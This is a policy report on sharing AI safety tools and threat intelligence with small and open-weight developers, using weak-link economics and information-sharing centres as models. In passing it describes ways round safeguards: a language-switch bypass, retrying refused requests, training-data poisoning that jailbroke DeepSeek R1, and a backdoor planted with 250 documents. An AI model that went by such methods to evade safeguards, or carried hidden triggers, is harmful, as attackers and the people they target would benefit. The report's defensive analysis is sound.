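# Transferring AI safety capacity from frontier developers to small developers and open-weight builders

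## Why small developers' safeguards matter to everyone, and who pays for them

AI safety capacity is the knowledge, tools, staff and access that a developer needs to find and reduce the dangers of its own models. A few large companies employ teams that track attackers, test models for dangerous abilities and build filters around them, while many smaller groups publish capable models with little or no safety staff. Proposals to pass some of this capacity on to smaller groups rest on the claim that people who want to misuse AI can choose among models, and that a well-guarded model protects few people if a poorly guarded one can do the same job.

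### The developers and what they can share

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, in late 2026 chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They mostly sell access over the internet and keep their best models on their own servers, where they can monitor requests and close accounts. A small developer builds or adapts models without a large safety staff. A typical example is a start-up that tunes an existing model for hospital paperwork. An open-weight builder, large or small, publishes the weights of a model it has trained or modified. Weights are the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can download them and run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" because many of these releases leave out the training data or the full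 code, but the weights are what matter for misuse.

The leading open-weight builders are Chinese companies, and they are not all small. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models) are young firms, but Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, is among the largest technology companies. Google and OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed, have also released open-weight ones. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. Safety practice also varied. The French company Mistral had published a framework for filtering inputs but no further testing of capabilities, and Meta had released its most advanced open series without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though it could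 certainly have afforded one. Free tools help developers that lack means much more than those that have the means and choose not to use them.

One developer can pass four kinds of capacity to another. Threat intelligence is information on who is misusing AI systems, how they do it, and how others can recognise them. Anthropic disrupted a cyber espionage campaign in November 2025, and it has reported that the most dangerous users can be identified by the techniques they ask for, but not by the platform they come through. A small developer with that finding knows what to search for in its own logs. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and flags those that break a policy, such as a filter that stops a reply containing instructions for a nerve agent. A red-team finding is a weakness that people or programs discover by attacking a model in order to fix it, such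 as a model answering a request in Zulu that it refuses in English. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that shows whether a model could help somebody grow a pathogen.

Not every developer can use all four. Threat intelligence and classifiers are most useful to a company that runs the model itself and sees the traffic. Once users have downloaded the weights, an open-weight builder can't see how they use the model, and they can leave the classifier switched off. Red-team findings and evaluations are used before release, so they suit open-weight builders better.

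### The weak-link argument in numbers

Suppose an attacker can choose between two models. Model A has a capability of 100 and safeguards (measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help) that block 99% of misuse. Model B has a capability of 70 and safeguards that block 20%. A crude measure of what the attacker gets from each model is its capability multiplied by the share of misuse that gets through. This is 100 × 0.01 = 1 for A and 70 × 0.80 = 56 for B, so the attacker does better with B.

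| Situation | From A | From B | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 56 | 56 |
| A blocks 99.9% instead of 99% | 0.1 | 56 | 56 |
| B blocks 90% instead of 20% | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| The task needs a capability of 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The attacker deletes B's safeguards | 1 | 70 | 70 |

Tightening A's safeguards tenfold changes nothing, because the attacker was not using A. Raising B's block rate to 90% cuts the harm to an eighth. Further work on B keeps reducing the harm until B blocks about 98.6% of misuse, when both models yield 1 and A's safeguards begin to matter again. Schneier reaches the same conclusion in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, arguing that the big AI companies' guardrails will not work in the long term because smaller, cheaper open models that run on people's own computers are becoming available.

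If a third model, C, has a capability of 50 and no safeguards, it yields 50 to an attacker, so the work on B lowers the attacker's best option only from 56 to 50. Helping one weakly guarded developer achieves little while others of similar capability remain weakly guarded.

The argument also fails outright in two situations. The first is when a harmful task needs more capability than B has. If the task needs 80, the attacker can only use A, and every improvement to A's safeguards counts in full. This protection lasts only until weaker models like B reach 80, so its value depends on how fast they catch up. The second is when users can remove the safeguards. Someone who holds B's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, and B then provides its full 70 whatever its developer did, unless the developer removed the dangerous knowledge before release. A transfer that raises B's measured score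 from 20% to 90% may therefore have no effect on the people it was meant to stop.

### Why the weakest developer underinvests

Economists have studied this structure since the early 1980s. A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they paid for it, which invites free-riding, or taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others. Economists had usually assumed that the total supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possible rules. Under a weakest-link rule the supply equals the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule it equals the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the builders' combined effort, on the smallest effort if the enemy will come over the wall at its lowest point,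 or on the largest effort if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

Varian then applied the three rules to computer security. In his model each participant *i* values a working system at *v*, pays *c* for each unit of effort, and chooses an effort *x*. Under the weakest-link rule with two participants, each one's payoff is

*v* × P(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) − *c* × *x*,

where P is the probability that the system holds. Effort beyond the partner's is wasted, so each participant matches the other, but only up to the point where one more unit costs more than it is worth to that participant alone. Any common level from zero up to the lower of the two stopping points is stable. The best that uncoordinated participants can reach is that lower stopping point, which belongs to whoever has the smallest ratio of benefit to cost. Adding participants whose costs differ makes matters worse, since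 a larger group is likely to include somebody for whom effort is dearer still. When efforts simply add up, a larger group makes the system more reliable.

The main problem with a weakest-link good is therefore that one participant cares less, or has to pay more, and everyone else is stuck at that participant's level. Ordinary free-riding is less of a problem, because a participant who slacks lowers the level he himself enjoys. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best-shot, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this.

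AI models only partly fit the pure form. Attackers differ in skill and in what they want, so some will use A even when B is easier, and A's safeguards will always have some value. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses a softer category, "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others also matter. Its examples include dikes and computer viruses. AI safeguards probably fit this category better, which moderates the conclusion. A frontier developer should not neglect its own models in order to help others.

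### A worked example of who pays

Suppose each developer must spend 4 to install one unit of protection. A frontier firm values each unit of common protection at 10, because a serious attack using any developer's model could bring new regulation or public anger on the whole industry. A small developer values it at 2. Under the weakest-link rule, a unit of common protection exists only if every developer has installed it.

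Without help, the small developer would spend 4 to gain 2, so it does nothing, and the frontier firm's own spending of 4 would be wasted. If the frontier firm pays for both, it spends 8 and receives 10, so it gains 2 even without any charitable motive. With two small developers, paying for everyone would cost 12 and the frontier firm would lose 2, so it doesn't pay. The protection would be worth 14 to the three of them together (10 + 2 + 2), which is more than it costs, but none of them gains enough to pay for it alone.

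Pooling solves this. If two frontier firms face two small developers, each firm pays for itself and one small developer, spends 8 and comes out ahead by 2. Neither can leave the payment to the other, because the protection collapses if either withdraws. If the same two firms face only one small developer, either could pay the whole extra cost and still come out ahead by 2, but the firm that lets the other pay comes out ahead by 6, so both may wait. The free-riding that the weakest-link rule discourages among those who install the protection then returns among its potential sponsors.

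Frontier firms can also afford to support only a limited number of small developers. If they split the costs evenly, each breaks even when there are one and a half small developers per frontier firm. Three frontier firms can pay for four small developers, at about 9.3 per frontier firm, but not five. The real ratio is far higher, so at these prices a pool of frontier firms could protect only the few small developers whose models are capable enough to matter.

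Two changes in the terms would let a frontier firm support more small developers. First, small developers can each contribute the 2 that the protection is worth to them. A single frontier firm can then support two of them for 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and still gain. Second, the firm can share a tool it has already built, such as a classifier, which it does not need to train again for each recipient. If passing on the finished tool costs 1 instead of 4, the firm can supply five small developers for 4 + 5 = 9. Much of the case for sharing safety tools rests on this difference between the cost of making a tool and the cost of copying it.

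The figure of 10 is an assumption, and competition may lower it. Small developers are sometimes rivals of frontier firms, and a firm that helps a rival saves it money and gives up a selling point. Relations with the Chinese open-weight builders are worse, because American companies accuse some of them of training their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). Frontier firms may be least willing to help the developers whose weak safeguards matter most.

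Varian considered a legal alternative to sponsorship: a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and only a participant who falls below it pays for the damage. This can produce the right effort under the weakest-link rule, whereas making a participant pay for every failure does not in general do so. However, a negligence rule shifts the cost to the small developer, and a court may have nobody to hold liable if an anonymous group has put weights online.

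### Money or finished tools

A sponsor can give cash or provide the protection itself. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared the two. As Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) summarise the result in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, cash can leave both sides better off than gifts in kind when donor and recipient are equally efficient at producing the good. That condition does not hold for a biological-weapons classifier, which a frontier developer with years of attack data can build for far less money than a ten-person company could. This is a reason to give the small company the classifier rather than cash.

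Lei and colleagues also modeled when a rich participant should give at all. Two countries divide their wealth between private consumption and a shared weakest-link good, and both put weight α on the shared good. The rich country gains from giving only if the poor one holds less than α/(1 + α) of their joint wealth, which is a third when α is one half. Above that threshold, the rich country gives nothing and the poor country's means limit the good for both. Over a middle range of inequality, provided α is above about 0.26, cash and gifts in kind lead to the same outcome in the model.

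They tested that equivalence on 140 students in New Zealand, who played a rich or a poor country in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. Each pair shared ten units of play money, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. Donors could not attach conditions, so recipients could spend cash privately. Cash produced more of the shared good when the inequality was milder, but gifts in kind produced more when it was stronger. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind in both settings, even where this was not in their interest. The pairs generally produced too little of the good whatever the method.

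The gap between a frontier developer and a small one is much wider than 8.25 to 1.75, so the experiment supports giving finished tools rather than grants. The evidence is weak, though, because the players were students in pairs and nobody in the game was trying to break through the weakest point. A recipient also needs staff to install a safety tool and keep it current, and one without such staff may need a grant instead.

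### Do attackers move to less guarded models?

This argument assumes that attackers choose the model with weaker safeguards. Evidence from autumn 2026 partly supports that. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, three officials of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion step by step; security teams originally built them to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the officials as explaining that the attacks cost little because the frameworks are "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which a company sells access to a model on its own servers.

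Open models are the B of the example, and attackers' use of them is what we would expect from the weak-link argument. An earlier NCSC assessment had forecast it, judging that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open models because only the most capable states could build their own. But the resellers provide access to closed models, so attackers who buy from them are still using A, or something like it. The officials did not say how attackers' use divides between the two. They also described the open models as cheap, so some hackers may have chosen them for their price rather than to avoid another model's safeguards.

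The report is clearer about capability. The officials stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack was new and that the tools gave no ability beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. In the example's terms, these tasks need a capability well below 70, so the threshold that would make B irrelevant does not protect against this kind of crime, though it may still protect against rarer and more demanding attacks.

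*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a talk by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. Loui said that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome. If a model refuses a request, the attacker can open a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert commands into a database.

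The figure of 7 for an improved model B assumes that an attacker gives up after one blocked request. If the attacker makes ten attempts and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and B's figure rises to roughly 46. With A's 99% block rate, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 10%. A moderately good safeguard therefore protects much less against a patient attacker than its score suggests, particularly on a downloaded model, where nobody can close the attacker's account after repeated refusals.

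No one observes misusers moving from frontier developers' models to others. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's threat reports, notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. If misuse falls at a frontier developer, safeguards may have deterred people, or those people may have moved to other models.

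Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, is sceptical of the danger. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, the model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026, had become open-weight at once. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had by then reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of change. Weeks later, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier judgment but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert's main reason for calm is that finding a flaw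 is only one of several steps in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit.

The episode bears on the weak-link argument in two ways. An open model matched a closed model's feared ability within about half a year, so B's lower capability gives only short-lived protection. Multiplying capability by leakage also overstates harm, because it leaves out the target's defences. Lambert wrote before the NCSC reported its rise in attacks, which weakens the argument from silence. However, the NCSC named no model, and no public evidence ties the rise to GLM-5.3.

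Money for safeguards could instead be spent on the target's defences. The NCSC officials held that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. If so, a pound spent on patching hospital systems may prevent more harm than a pound spent on a developer's classifier. According to Varian, when the outcome depends on the difference between the attacker's and defender's efforts, the side with the lower ratio of cost to gain prevails. A defender with that advantage needs to do only enough to make the attacker give up, but a defender without it has to go all out and still faces attacks. Cheap open models have lowered the attacker's costs. Better safeguards on those models would raise those costs again where the safeguards hold, while patching lowers the attacker's gain.

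### The case for openness

Many companies reject the idea that open-weight models are mainly a weak point, and have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July to American policymakers. Fortune (2026) described the coalition behind it as led by Nvidia and Microsoft. AI News (2026) counted about two dozen signatories on 24 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later signatories. The August version also lists Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

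The signatories accept that developers cannot control open weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they deny that this justifies restricting open weights. They argue that defenders who face attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable strength to detect and simulate attacks, and that open models give them this without a vendor's permission. Outside researchers can also examine open models and fix the problems they find, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. In a market with only a few closed providers, each one is a single point of failure. They also argue on economic grounds that open weights let start-ups and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and create competition in chips, cloud services and applications.

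The competition argument is stronger than the security argument. The weak-link arithmetic leaves out the value of cheaper and more widely available AI, and a government that acted on it alone could end up protecting the largest companies from their rivals. The security argument needs evidence that the signatories do not supply. AI News observed that they cite no data on vulnerabilities or incidents, and that Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more hardware when more organisations run their own models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a September warning from David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who co-wrote the November post, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For now, attackers and defenders with equal access to a model do not benefit from it equally.

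In the example, the harm from Model B with its original safeguards is 56. To reduce it to 7 without changing B, organisations under attack would have to stop seven out of every eight attacks that the model makes possible. This is conceivable, given the NCSC's view that nearly all of them are preventable, but thousands of organisations would have to do work that many have put off for years. Better safeguards on B require action from only one developer, though they fail if users delete them.

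Supporters of transfer and the signatories of the letter agree on more than the dispute over restrictions suggests. A small developer that receives a good classifier or a set of tests stays in the market and can keep publishing its weights. The signatories ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, so taxpayers would pay part of the cost. In the worked example, a public funder would pay for the two small developers that no frontier firm would support alone, because the benefit of 14 exceeds the cost of 12.

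## Cybersecurity information-sharing centres (ISACs)

In 1998 a US presidential directive called on industries to pool their warnings about cyberattacks. They do this through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), with separate ISACs for banks, hospitals and electricity companies. An ISAC collects threat intelligence from its members, checks it and passes it on to the rest, so a small organisation that cannot afford its own analysts can learn from an attack on a large one. Small AI developers would need a similar service. The US government has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025.

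### How one warning travels

Suppose several employees of a mid-sized bank receive an email that links to a fake login page. The bank belongs to the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), so its security staff handle the case under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*. They write down what happened and list the indicators of compromise, which are traces that others could search for, such as the sender's address and the fake page's domain name. They send the report through the centre's portal, by email or directly to its analysts, and mark it with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely recipients may share it.

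| Level | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients whom the source names |
| Amber | Staff of the recipient organisation who need to know, and contractors who have promised confidentiality |
| Green | Also peers, trusted government bodies and infrastructure partners, but never through public channels |
| White (Clear in the newer version) | Anyone |

If the bank doesn't choose a colour, Amber applies. A firm that later leaves FS-ISAC must still keep confidential any Red and Amber material it received.

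Software confirms that the report came from a member, pulls out the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and outside databases. An analyst then assesses the report and prepares an alert, which omits the bank's name unless the bank agrees to be named. Anonymity makes reporting easier because a bank that admits an intrusion may alarm its customers or attract an investigation. FS-ISAC also keeps regulators out of its channels, except for staff who protect the regulator's own systems, and shares a member's information with governments only with that member's permission.

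Other members receive the alert in two forms. According to FS-ISAC, the text version describes the threat, its severity and what to do about it. The machine-readable version lists the indicators in a standard format called STIX, which a bank's computers can collect automatically. The bank's mail filter can then block the fake page before anybody has read the alert.

### Two centres and two ways of paying

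Members fund FS-ISAC through annual dues, which it sets by each firm's exposure to cyber risk, using measures such as assets and revenue. According to the 2024 tax return in Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*, the centre had more than 5,000 members and 113 employees. Its revenue had grown from $4.1 million in 2011 to $50.9 million. About 98% of that came from programme services, which include dues, and none came from grants.

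The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), serves American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, including school districts and public hospitals. Federal support began in 2005 (Route Fifty, *‘It’s not over’*, 2026), and membership was free. In March 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced a $10 million cut, and federal funding ended that September (Route Fifty, *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center*, 2025). The government cited overlap with other federal programmes and a change of priorities (GovTech, *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*). CIS spent about $1 million a month of its own money on the centre during 2025 and then had to charge for membership.

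| | FS-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 5,000 (2024) | 18,574 when federal funding ended; 5,618 in June 2026 |
| Who pays | Members | The federal government until September 2025; now members, or states on behalf of their local bodies |
| Price per year | Dues by size and risk; revenue averages about $10,000 per member | From at most $1,495 for the smallest bodies to $29,995 for the largest |
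| Staff | 113 | Cut after the loss of funding; number not given |

MS-ISAC kept about 30% of its members, according to CIS figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive. In June, the remaining members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies that had joined on their own and 2,895 organisations that had joined through a membership their state had bought. Writing for CIS in *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee confirms that membership passed 5,000 in the first half of 2026 and presents this as growth under the new model.

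The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* puts the organisations eligible under paid statewide memberships at close to 28,000, and compares this with a historical peak of just over 19,000 members. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 28,000 includes every organisation whose state has paid, whether or not it has enrolled. Texas alone bought access for more than 6,000 public bodies, which is more than the centre's entire enrolled membership in June. If the 28,000 figure also dates from about then, only around one in ten of the organisations whose state had paid had enrolled. Price therefore explains only part of the low membership, since a small organisation may not join even when somebody else pays.

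Local governments that didn't pay for membership, and had no state to pay for them, lost the fastest parts of the service. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* lists round-the-clock monitoring and tailored intelligence among the benefits that now require membership. Non-members can still use a free feed of indicators, but it contains only indicators from open sources and those that analysts no longer see in members' active cases. Analysts' reports reach non-members about two weeks late and security advisories typically within 72 hours, whereas the AI agent that broke into the healthcare organisation in Argentina needed 90 minutes.

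Small governments may also find it harder to keep affordable insurance, because insurers consider ISAC membership. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programmes and concluding that membership was not worth the price, and other states left because they had already set their budgets for the year when the fees arrived. Harm from these departures is plausible, but neither CIS nor Cybersecurity Dive reports whether attacks have succeeded more often in places that left.

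### Who contributes and who only receives

An ISAC is a club good, meaning that members share its benefits and can exclude outsiders. Excluding those who do not pay is the usual way to prevent free-riding, but in an ISAC it leaves out the organisations that are easiest to attack.

In the previous section's terms, producing a warning resembles a best-shot good, the kind most prone to free-riding, because one good report is enough for everybody. We should therefore expect a few well-staffed members to write most reports. The centre still has good reason to let the other members read them, since an extra copy costs almost nothing and using a warning is closer to the weakest-link case, at least where one member's failure endangers the others.

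There are few good public figures on which ISAC members submit warnings and which only read them, but MS-ISAC's recent loss of members provides indirect evidence. When about 70% of its members left, its three main streams of data dipped only slightly, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so those members had evidently supplied little of the data. The Center for Internet Security (CIS)'s *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* counts just over 1,100 network sensors that detect intrusions and feed the centre's intelligence. Even if each sensor had been at a different organisation, only about 6% of the old membership would have had one. CIS says its intelligence is as good as before, despite the loss of staff. CIS sells memberships, so it has an interest in saying this, but the steady flow of data supports the claim.

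Sharing is voluntary for FS-ISAC members at every level, and the centre rewards it with influence. It considers a person's record of sharing before admitting them to a regional threat committee, which sets the official threat level. Public information counts as a submission only if the firm can tie it to an event of its own, so members cannot build this record by forwarding news from the internet. MS-ISAC relies more on automated sharing. A sensor on a county's network sends in data without anyone there having to decide to share, which suits members with no time to write reports.

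Tiered dues make large firms pay most of the cost, but they also affect what small firms get. FS-ISAC has nine tiers, and only the top five vote for the board. In its 2024 list of benefits, the top tier had unlimited logins to the alert system and the bottom tier had one. The top four tiers received the machine-readable feed as part of their dues, the next three could buy it, and the lowest two were not offered it. Small firms are the least likely to have someone reading alerts all day, so they arguably have the most to gain from using the feed to block threats automatically, provided they own equipment that can do so.

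FS-ISAC offers small institutions a limited service that could also suit small AI developers. American community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only the warnings the centre considers critical to the sector, without access to its discussion platforms. A bank with one IT manager can act on a few urgent messages a year more easily than on a daily stream.

Small members need staff and money to act on warnings. CIS cites a 2024 survey of government organisations in which 73% named insufficient funding as a security concern and 33% named a shortage of cybersecurity professionals. MS-ISAC's best response has been to do part of the work for its members. For example, its domain-blocking service stops members' computers from connecting to web addresses that analysts have identified as malicious, which protects a county clerk who clicks on one of those links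 even if the clerk never read a warning. This supports the earlier case for providing finished tools rather than money, and suggests that finished tools are also better than bulletins.

An ISAC can deliver a frontier developer's tools in the same way. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local organisations, including MS-ISAC members, use OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses, decide which are urgent and fix them. The partners plan to publish guidance based on the results. The ISAC already knows thousands of small organisations and has agreements with them, so OpenAI does not have to reach each one itself. A frontier developer would face the same problem with small AI companies, although the recipients in this pilot use AI rather than develop it.

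### The AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security to establish an AI-ISAC with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. Its purpose, according to the plan as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, was to promote "the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. Under that wording, power companies and hospitals have at least as strong a claim on the centre as AI developers.

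CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, already had a procedure for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Its AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook guides companies and foreign partners in making these reports voluntarily. According to CISA, it also covers the protections for those who share information and what the agency does with a report. Organisations can ask to join the partnership behind the playbook, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, so a small developer has had somewhere to send a warning. But the procedure does not give developers a steady stream of checked warnings in return, and the administration has since greatly reduced CISA's staff.

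In February 2026 the AI-ISAC existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, said several options were under discussion and he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports two of his concerns: the government did not want to duplicate what private companies might already be doing, and it had not yet decided how to balance government and industry leadership. The leading AI companies already had their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum.

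There was still no public sign of a launch in early December 2026, and other bodies had taken over related work. A June executive order (Federal Register, 2026) directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found and get patches distributed. CISA meanwhile created ANCHOR-CI, a framework for working with infrastructure operators (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

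On 4 October President Trump announced another task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) noted that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts thought the group could struggle without the agency. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters.

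Little of this work would improve a small developer's safeguards. The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, including those that AI systems discover. A start-up that joined might learn that its web server needs a patch, but not which prompts people are using to get attack code out of models like its own, or how to recognise the accounts sending them.

### The dispute over membership

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose an AI-ISAC through which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. They worry that an attacker might secretly alter a model, for example by planting text in its training data so that a certain phrase later triggers harmful behaviour. A foreign intelligence service would gain most from altering the few models that government and industry depend on, which is a reason to start with the developers of those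 models. A small membership is also more practical, because agencies will share secret information only with people they have vetted, and each additional member could leak it.

Banerjee and Aarne do not extend their security requirements to developers behind the frontier, because they want to spare smaller projects the cost of compliance. That reason has no bearing on whether small developers should receive warnings, and the evidence in *AI Integrity* suggests that they should. The paper describes an attack that has already happened to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the model's training data and let users get past its safeguards. *AI Integrity* also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters using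 only 250 malicious documents. Small developers train and adapt models of that size, often on the same public data as everyone else, so a warning about a poisoned source would be as useful to them as to OpenAI.

Others define the group more widely. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. Sharing information on threats and incidents "across AI labs, industry, and government" ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. An open collection of trusted security tools and guidance, which a small developer could use without joining an organisation, ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Several of the authors work for companies that sell security services and would profit from some of the recommendations, but they do not list information sharing among those that serve their business.

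In July the White House announced a related body, a coordination group under the June order. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source models, though National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not name them. The American candidates that Insurance Journal mentions are Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Reflection, and the first two are among the world's largest companies. The group may therefore include open-weight builders but still exclude small ones.

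### What a seat for small developers would require

An AI-ISAC would first have to decide who counts as a developer. FS-ISAC admits mainly regulated financial firms, so it can rely on licensing for much of its vetting. AI developers need no licence, so a criminal could register a company, publish a slightly altered model and apply. Vetting also matters more than it does in banking, because a warning about a jailbreak can help attackers as well as defenders. Anyone who reads a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it, whereas the domain name of a fake login page is of little use to another thief. The Traffic Light Protocol gives no protection against a recipient who intends to break it. The centre would need to check applicants' identities and bind them by contract, as MS-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* (2026) does with its terms for exchanging information. These requirements would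 exclude anonymous groups that publish weights.

FS-ISAC's critical-warnings arrangement would reduce the risk. A small developer could receive the signs of an attack and a fix for it, while the working attack prompt stayed at Red, shared only among the few companies that need it to repair their models. For a developer that hosts its own model, the fix could be an update to a safety classifier, so it would not need an analyst to interpret a written bulletin. An open-weight builder has no traffic to filter, so it would instead need warnings about poisoned data during training and about newly found weaknesses before release.

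Membership of an AI-ISAC would probably have to be free, or nearly free, for small developers. MS-ISAC's smallest members pay at most $1,495 a year, far less than the cost of an analyst, yet the introduction of fees drove away thousands of organisations. In June, MS-ISAC had 1,592 members in this lowest price band and subsidised 254 of them, so the rest can have brought in no more than about $2 million a year. A sponsor could easily replace that sum, and an AI-ISAC that charged small members would gain little money and lose many of the developers it most needed to reach. The sponsor would also have to commit for years, since MS-ISAC lost most of its members within months of losing its federal grant. Statewide memberships show that an AI-ISAC would have to seek out and enrol small developers as well as cover their fees.

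In return, small developers could report the attacks they see. MS-ISAC's sensors suggest a way to do this without extra staff. A company that runs a shared classifier could let it report the attack patterns it blocks. Users' privacy would limit what the reports could contain, and companies would want to know that sharing was lawful. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that the 2015 US act protecting companies when they share cyber threat information was close to expiring in November 2026, when industry associations asked Congress to extend it for ten years. Small members would also need some say in what the centre shares. If only the largest sponsors voted, as only the upper tiers do at FS-ISAC, frontier developers would decide how much help their smaller rivals received.

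Membership rules of this kind are unlikely to bring in the leading Chinese open-weight builders. A centre that exchanges intelligence with American security agencies would be very unlikely to admit DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, although attackers can download their models as easily as any others. Those companies could see only what the centre released publicly, which attackers could also read.

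## The shared database of terrorist content for online platforms

The largest social media companies share warnings that would be of little use to an attacker who obtained them. When one platform finds a terrorist image or video, it gives the others a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, without sharing the file itself. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when Islamic State was spreading propaganda on their sites. GIFCT later admitted smaller platforms, and in 2020 it became an independent nonprofit. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, ran the hash database until GIFCT took it over in 2022.

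### How a fingerprint works

A hash is a string of digits that software computes from a file. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) describes the two types in GIFCT's database. A cryptographic hash matches only one exact file, because any change to the file produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash stays almost the same when the picture changes only a little.

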